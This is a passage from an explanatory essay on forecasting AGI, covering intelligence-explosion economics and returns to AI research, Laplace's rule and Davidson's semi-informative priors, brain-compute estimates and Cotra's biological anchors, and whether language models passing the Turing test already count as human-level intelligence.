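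The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, with each improvement half the size of the last. Every machine would be better than its designer, but none would ever reach 120. Each generation might also take longer than the one before. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about the size and speed of the improvements. Chalmers supplied one, which he called the proportionality thesis: if the designers become more intelligent by some amount, the systems they can design become more intelligent by as much.

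### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated the missing premise as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, a few inches at a time. After each pull the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, and the number kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. The last pull had raised k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, from just below 1 to 1.0006.

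Yudkowsky set out three cases for AI, with an argument for each. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For many problems in computer science, each equal improvement in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself might then gain only log(w). Using natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908 when w = 1,000. If the AI reinvests that gain, the next one is 6.915, and further reinvestment barely increases it.

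In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would matter much compared with the rest of the economy.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. The argument for this is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could.

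Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified. It is hard to draw conclusions from it because evolution and engineers search in different ways, and *Homo sapiens* owes much of its success to language and accumulated culture, not only to brain design. He pointed out that Fermi could calculate when the pile would go critical because he understood neutrons, but nobody understands minds well enough to make a similar calculation for AI. Economists have since tried to estimate something like k from data.

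### The standard model

Most of this work uses a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to study economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the computing needed for the same result. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if it is 0.5, twice the effort brings 1.4 times the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

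While people do all the research, R depends on hiring, and progress slows if hiring stops. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

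The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | As long | 1.19 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| All ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |

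With β = 0.8, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

No real process could reach the mathematical limit. A fixed stock of chips does a finite number of calculations a second, and every task needs some minimum number of them. Particular improvements have limits too. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient in that respect. Experiments also take time, and after about 38 doublings, the next one would have to take less than a day under the model. So β must eventually rise, or the model must fail in some other way, and what matters in practice is how many doublings happen before then.

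The columns differ less at the start than the word "explosion" suggests. The first five doublings take 23 months with β = 0.8 and 30 months with β = 1, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart in real data.

Even if r is below 1, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose that handing research over to AI suddenly multiplies research effort tenfold. With β = 1.25, the next doubling takes 0.6 months instead of six, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. It takes more than 13 doublings for the pace to return to one every six months. By then, 28 months have passed and the software is 10,000 times as efficient. This assumes that nothing else slows progress, which is generous.

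### Estimating the returns to research

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, took research effort at the leading companies to have roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also collected estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives very different answers, depending on which estimate goes in:

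| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training on text, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training on text, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training on text, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Growth rates here are logarithms, so the last row is ln 10/ln 3. If effort only doubled each year, the middle row would become 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues used 1.0 in their calculation, a reasonable middle value but also exactly the threshold.

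Evidence from other software is just as mixed. In 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI studied the returns to research in several fields. They estimated returns somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and somewhat above 1 for image recognition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise this work as showing that returns above 1 are possible, though the evidence is imperfect. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), drawing partly on the same estimates, argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI had fully automated AI research.

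The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that the hypothesis requires growth to continue through many doublings, and that nobody has produced strong enough evidence that it would. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. For instance, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

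The same figures can also be read as evidence against a fizzle. Over those four decades or so, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of density (r was about 5), even though ideas became much harder to find. No explosion followed, because denser chips did not do the research. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out acceleration, which depends on how fast they set in.

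Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. This is a good reason to doubt that a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make a machine a thousand times as intelligent, even if intelligence could be measured that way. It is a weaker reason to doubt the feedback in the model, where the gain comes from running more AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. His other objections include physical limits and bottlenecks, and the bottlenecks are probably the more serious problem for the next few years.

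### Work that cannot be sped up

By Amdahl's law, if 20% of AI research work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most five times as fast (1/0.2). More efficient software doesn't change this limit. A fivefold speed-up would still be dramatic, since it would fit ten years of progress into two, but research would then move at a higher constant speed instead of continuing to accelerate.

The formula is again too pessimistic because it assumes that every advance needs the same fixed mix of inputs. Even if only people can judge which results are worth following up, nearly free AI labour could give them fifty careful analyses of each question, so they could decide faster and make fewer mistakes.

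Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A fixed recipe has σ = 0, and the higher σ is, the more easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derived the limit on the speed-up when AI can do all but a share h of the tasks:

maximum speed-up = (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

With h = 0.2 and σ = 0, this gives the familiar factor of 5. The factor rises to 10 with σ = 0.3 and to 62 with σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli used. So the limit depends as much on how flexible research is as on how much of it AI can do, and nobody knows σ precisely for AI research.

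For any fixed h there is still a limit, so progress can keep accelerating only if AI also keeps taking over more of the tasks. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, therefore splits the returns to research in two. Efficiency returns measure how fast the supply of AI researchers grows, and capability returns measure how fast the limit rises. Both must exceed 1 for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If AI learns more tasks but runs no more efficiently, the same chips must do more and more work.

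He estimated capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. The most important unknown was how fast efficiency is growing. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

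The 49% is the share of simulations in which recent trends, continued indefinitely, would be enough to produce an explosion, not the probability that one will happen. The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, and Naam's OpenAI figures suggest that progress on real work has recently been slower. If so, capability returns are probably lower than 3.45. Tadepalli also left out a possible bottleneck, the computing power that experiments need.

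### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas on real models. A million machines doing this research without rest would have plenty of ideas, but if each idea needed a large training run, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips, unless better planning let them learn as much from smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which of these effects is stronger, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, computing is probably a good substitute for researchers. If they hardly changed the mix, each needs the other.

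When Whitfill and Wu measured computing in raw calculations, they found σ = 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace it. But AI models grew enormously over those years, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive. When they instead measured computing by how many such experiments a company could afford, they found σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and computing must be used in fixed proportions.

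These results have almost opposite implications. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only r > 1. If σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for half of research effort, it requires r > 2. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if it would also explode with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

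The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with experiments taking about 90% of the company's research computing and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio cancels out if the true ratio never changed, but if it did change, the second version could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of experiments stayed constant.

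People who expect a fast acceleration can also reply that the size of a useful experiment isn't fixed. If researchers can reliably predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, and find that it doesn't change their conditions as long as AI is no better than people at such predictions. If AI kept getting better at them, the same number of chips could run more and more useful experiments.

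But some improvements only work at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster in the largest models than in small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would achieve nothing until somebody built bigger computers. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers looked for methods that suit bigger computers because they knew bigger computers were coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found other methods.

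An experiment would probably settle more than reanalyzing the old data. A company could randomly give some of its teams more computing power and others more researchers, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers to estimate how much more they would get done with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

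AI doesn't do all the research today, so the condition r > 1 doesn't yet apply directly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists at METR and several universities, worked out a condition for partial automation. They model a loop in which more efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models raise research effort, and research effort makes software more efficient. If the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even if the number of people and chips stays fixed.

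They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means about 15% more research effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

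The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody could show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even that too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up and because research takes more than labour. They concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

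This conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%. The threshold also applies to the current strength of the link, while the 9% is an average since early 2025. In Anthropic's Slack polls, the reported speed-up doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. Taken at face value, that is more than 15% a point if those models are less than five points apart. The polls are weak evidence, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

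Two of the paper's authors had warned in a July note for METR that the calibration was "very loose" and only a first draft. They did not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck was overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Slower loops could also help. Better AI models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make the next models better. In the fuller version of the model, the strengths of these loops add to that of the software loop. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of roughly 0.56, so the others would have to contribute about 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Fermi's pile worked in much the same way. The neutrons that uranium atoms released immediately gave it a k of only 0.9946, and a few delayed neutrons raised it above 1, so its reaction rate doubled every two minutes instead of every tenth of a second. An acceleration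 that depended on revenue and new chips would likewise be slower than one from software alone, and it would stop if companies could no longer get the power and chips they needed.

Even a loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's running costs, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would cut the total by just under half, and progress would then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

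Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. A contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can provides some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work. METR then let six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they added little. But people had already found most of the easier improvements, so the test shows more about how AI handles the harder ones than about how much it could improve a system that people hadn't yet optimised.

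An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop depends only on the skills that improve AI software, and the results of many of those are easy to check automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think this limited acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI might then improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge quickly. Such a system would not be AGI by most of the forecasters' definitions.

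## How can the date be estimated without relying on recent trends?

Forecasts based on the feedback loop depend on measurements from the last few years, and a small error in one of them can change the prediction from explosive growth to progress that dies out. Two older methods depend much less on recent progress. One starts from how long people have been trying to build a thinking machine, and the other from how much computation it took for a thinking animal to evolve.

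### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for a run of failures. Suppose that every year of AI research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that before the research begins, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the high values of p look much less likely than the low ones. The average of p, weighted in this way, is

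∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the chance of success in the next year.

AI research began in 1956, and by most definitions 70 years have passed without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 1/72, or 1.4%. For a longer period, we multiply the yearly chances of failure. Over ten years, the product is 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. So the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. By 2100 it is 74/145, or about 51%.

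The rule's starting assumption is implausible. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each attempt lasts two years, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) compares using the rule to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month, a guess that ignores what most people know about buildings.

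### Semi-informative priors

A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the evidence. Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted one that used some common sense about research but nothing about how close AI seemed to success. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In the simplest version of his method, the first attempt has a 1/N chance of success, and after n failures the next one has a chance of

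1/(N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson preferred N = 300 when each attempt is a year, and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. One of his comparisons was with 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved in a median of 75 years. He called all his comparisons fairly weak.

With N = 300, the formula gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when calculated from 2020. When calculated from 2026, it gives 2.6% for the next ten years and 17% by 2100, far below the figures from Laplace's rule.

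Seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370 here, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce it from 1/2 to 1/72. The failures are a good reply to someone who thought AGI would be easy, but they aren't enough to show that it can't be near, though people sometimes argue this. Someone who puts AGI at well under 5% by 2036 must have thought, before any research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

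### Counting researchers or compute

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI should count for more than a year in which fifty do, so Davidson tried treating each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, while AI research, judging by the number of papers, had grown by about 11%. At 11%, the total doubles every 6.6 years instead of every 16, so more attempts fit into the years before 2036, which raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%.

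He also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute ever used to develop a system. Compute had grown much faster still, and this version gave 15%. Part of the rise came from his giving half the weight to a late starting date, because he thought early computers were too weak for failures on them to be much evidence.

These were his estimates for the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
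| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, Davidson gave each unit a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1% to 18% and 5% to 35%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025.

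However, compute has grown faster than he allowed for. In his cautious scenario, the compute used in the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036, with a factor of 100 from cheaper computing and a factor of 20 from bigger budgets. It had already grown about 1,700-fold by 2025, according to estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4. The attempts made with that compute have failed, which counts slightly against AGI. But if the growth continues, far more attempts will be made before 2036 than he expected.

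A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson's approach partly answers this, because we can choose N by asking how likely success was in the first 20 or 50 years, and the length of a single trial then hardly matters. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs, which makes success in 1957 almost impossible. When he kept the chance of success in the first century fixed, his 4.2% estimate for 2036 rose to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred.

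The more serious weakness is that N is a guess. Changing it from 1,000 to 100 raises the chance by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%, and the formula provides no way to determine which value is right.

### How fast the brain calculates

Early forecasts based on biology compared computers directly with brains. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse's first computer, which did roughly one calculation a second. This amounts to a factor of 10¹⁵ over 75 years. He expected cheap devices with the raw power of a brain "soon". In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the cortex performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

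Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, made a more careful estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method was to count signals between neurons:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
- Simple models of what one signal does to the receiving neuron take 1 to 100 FLOP.

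Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within this range and that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, which neuroscientists understand better than most of the brain. Scaling up an old estimate of the retina's calculations gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, although these networks may use far more calculation than necessary. Carlsmith treated the higher range as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

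If his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right, ten of the $10,000 graphics processors he mentions could do as much calculation as a brain, and people have had the hardware for years. They still lack the software. Producing it as a neural network requires a training run, which takes vastly more calculation than using the finished network for a second.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimate in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". An anchor here is a guess, taken from biology, at how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives her median for each anchor, assuming the algorithms of 2020, and the weight she put on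 it:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much calculation as a brain does by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs at the brain's rate and learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
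| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network learns from tasks lasting weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much calculation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

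The horizon is how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, but a model learning to run a company might have to run one for years before anybody could score it. Cotra estimated the number of training examples from patterns researchers had found in existing networks, so a horizon a thousand times longer meant about a thousand times more compute. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

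The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution changed only the genome, which is tiny compared with a modern neural network. But each round of feedback required an animal to live and reproduce, so Cotra assumed a horizon of years. This long horizon makes the anchor's estimate high despite its small number of parameters.

### What follows from passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person reaches about thirty after 10⁹ seconds, and

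10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural equivalents. Another reason is that the unadjusted figure made it quite likely that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, would already be transformative.

Google's language model PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training computation in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or about 20 and 500 times the computation in a human upbringing.

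GPT-4 could not do most desk jobs unaided, so a lifetime's worth of calculation was not enough with the methods of 2023. One explanation is that a model trained with those methods learns less from each calculation than a brain does. A language model is trained on trillions of words, while a person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million by the age of thirty. Another explanation is that evolution has already prepared a newborn's brain for learning, so it is not the blank notebook Turing described. The lifetime anchor leaves out that preparation.

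The brain may also calculate faster than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, it would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime. Training GPT-4 took less than that, and training Grok 4 took only five times as much. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, the lifetime total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

If the search for AGI has an end point, passing the anchor without success can raise the chance that the next step succeeds. Suppose someone was sure that AGI would take between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and thought success equally likely at each of the 17 tenfold steps between them. Each step would start with a 5.9% chance. Grok 4 covered 2.7 of those steps, so if it isn't AGI, the next one has a chance of 1/14.3, or 7%. Under Laplace's rule, which has no end point, failure always lowers the chance. Davidson listed the lack of an end point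 among the weaknesses of his own method. The 7% figure, however, depends on the assumption that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough.

### Why Cotra's date came out late

Cotra's calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that most of her assumptions held up well and that one bad estimate made the date wrong.

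Cotra got the growth of spending and the falling price of computing roughly right. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That was an easy task by 2019, and progress on the hardest tasks turned out to be faster. She also lowered the study's rate, because a transformative model seemed harder to improve than an image classifier. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

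Assuming faster growth in compute and algorithms can bring the estimated date forward by about nine years. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times higher. If compute and algorithms together improve 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten says Cotra expected, closing that gap takes 20 years, until 2040. At 10.7-fold, the rate it gives for recent years, closing the gap takes less than 11 years, until about 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. In 2025, John Crox made a similar correction to a newer model by Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up research, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

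These corrected dates look more precise than they are. Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Combined with compute that grows 3.6-fold a year, those estimates put the medium-horizon anchor between 2027 and 2035. Even a model that reaches the anchor may not be transformative.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 or earlier from 15% to 35%, mainly because she lowered the bar for the AI she was forecasting. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, but came to think that one able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up progress on the rest.

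### Unknown algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain and a computer program use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected some new method to make the estimate irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method had appeared by early 2026, although reasoning models came closest. It adds that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did, since people had thirty years to find better methods if existing ones would take until the 2050s.

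*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI would take and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It says that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept her general model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. The criticism of the anchors is fair, because the rest of the model is mostly routine calculation of prices and budgets. But nobody can yet say how wrong the anchors were, because nobody has built AGI.

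Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms, but thinks the anchors can still set limits on when transformative AI is likely. A new algorithm can only reduce the computation needed for AGI, so it wouldn't invalidate an upper limit. The natural candidate for that limit is the amount of computation used by evolution, which produced intelligence without anyone understanding how it works.

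### What evolution cost, and whether it was lucky

Cotra's estimate of the computation done over evolution assumes that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one computed as much as a tiny worm. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If such creatures have existed for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, each would have averaged a few thousand FLOP per second.

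Even this upper limit may be too low. Creatures evolved among real oceans, weather and predators. As *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* points out, anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate an environment too, which would take far more computing power than storing text or running an Atari game. Engineers could probably leave out most of the weather, but nobody knows how much of the environment they could leave out before intelligence stopped being an advantage.

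Luck could matter much more, since any observers would find that evolution had produced them, however rarely it succeeds. If it succeeds on one suitable planet in a billion billion, the 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only a single successful run, and someone who had to repeat the process until it succeeded would need about 10⁵⁹ FLOP.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. Observers will exist if just one line of animals reaches human intelligence, so the other lines are more informative. Octopuses and crows both solve problems well. The last ancestor that people share with octopuses lived over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so considerable intelligence seems to have evolved at least twice. The path from simple nervous systems to clever animals therefore probably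 didn't require extreme luck.

This leaves the steps that happened only once. Some of them, such as the origin of life, don't matter to engineers, who can start with a computer. The step from apes to people does matter, but it took only several million years out of about four billion. If it had been very improbable, it probably wouldn't have happened so soon after apes appeared. The origin of neurons may have been a lucky step, but engineers already have artificial neurons that learn.

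So evolution was probably not so lucky that the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate is meaningless, but the estimate is too uncertain to be a firm upper limit. It also does little to narrow down the date, because a limit hundreds of trillions of times beyond the compute used in current training runs is compatible with AGI next year or next century.

### Setting these estimates against direct evidence

Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He said it stops being sensible to rely on a prior in this way when the date is already known, as it would be if Apple had announced when the next iPhone will come out. It also stops being sensible when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are going, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

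Benchmark scores and time horizons measure AI progress, but no one knows what score would amount to AGI, and Naam's figures from Google and OpenAI suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how much real work AI can do. A prior is therefore still useful, provided people are willing to revise it substantially.

Odds show how far. A 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 is odds of about 0.048 to 1. Suppose the progress of the last few years was ten times as likely to happen if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds then rise to 0.48 to 1, or 33%. Starting from the 12% that Laplace's rule gives, the same evidence leads to 58%. If the progress was only twice as likely, the answers are 9% and 22%. (Anyone who starts from Davidson's version that counts compute should use a smaller factor, because it already allows for some of the growth behind that progress.)

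The two starting points differ by a factor of three in odds, and the two readings of the evidence differ by a factor of five. Someone who thinks the last few years of progress reveal very little about AGI should stay fairly close to the long-run estimates. For everyone else, those estimates are mainly a reason to doubt forecasts near 0% or 100%, and their estimate of the date depends on what current systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

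## Why do some people think it is already here or a few years away?

Some people think machines already match human intelligence. They define thinking by behaviour, and Turing's standard gives them a fairly good argument.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had interrogators hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and decide after five minutes which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of human character, the interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time.

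The test was not very demanding, though. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's words into questions, as the human 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time when it wasn't instructed to play a character. A two-hour conversation with an interrogator who knows how language models go wrong, as in the harder Metaculus question, would be a much better test.

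In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They said people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. No person is an expert in every field, and everybody makes mistakes, so general intelligence can't require universal expertise or perfect reliability. They also considered physical skill separate from intelligence, since people who lose the use of their bodies don't become less intelligent.

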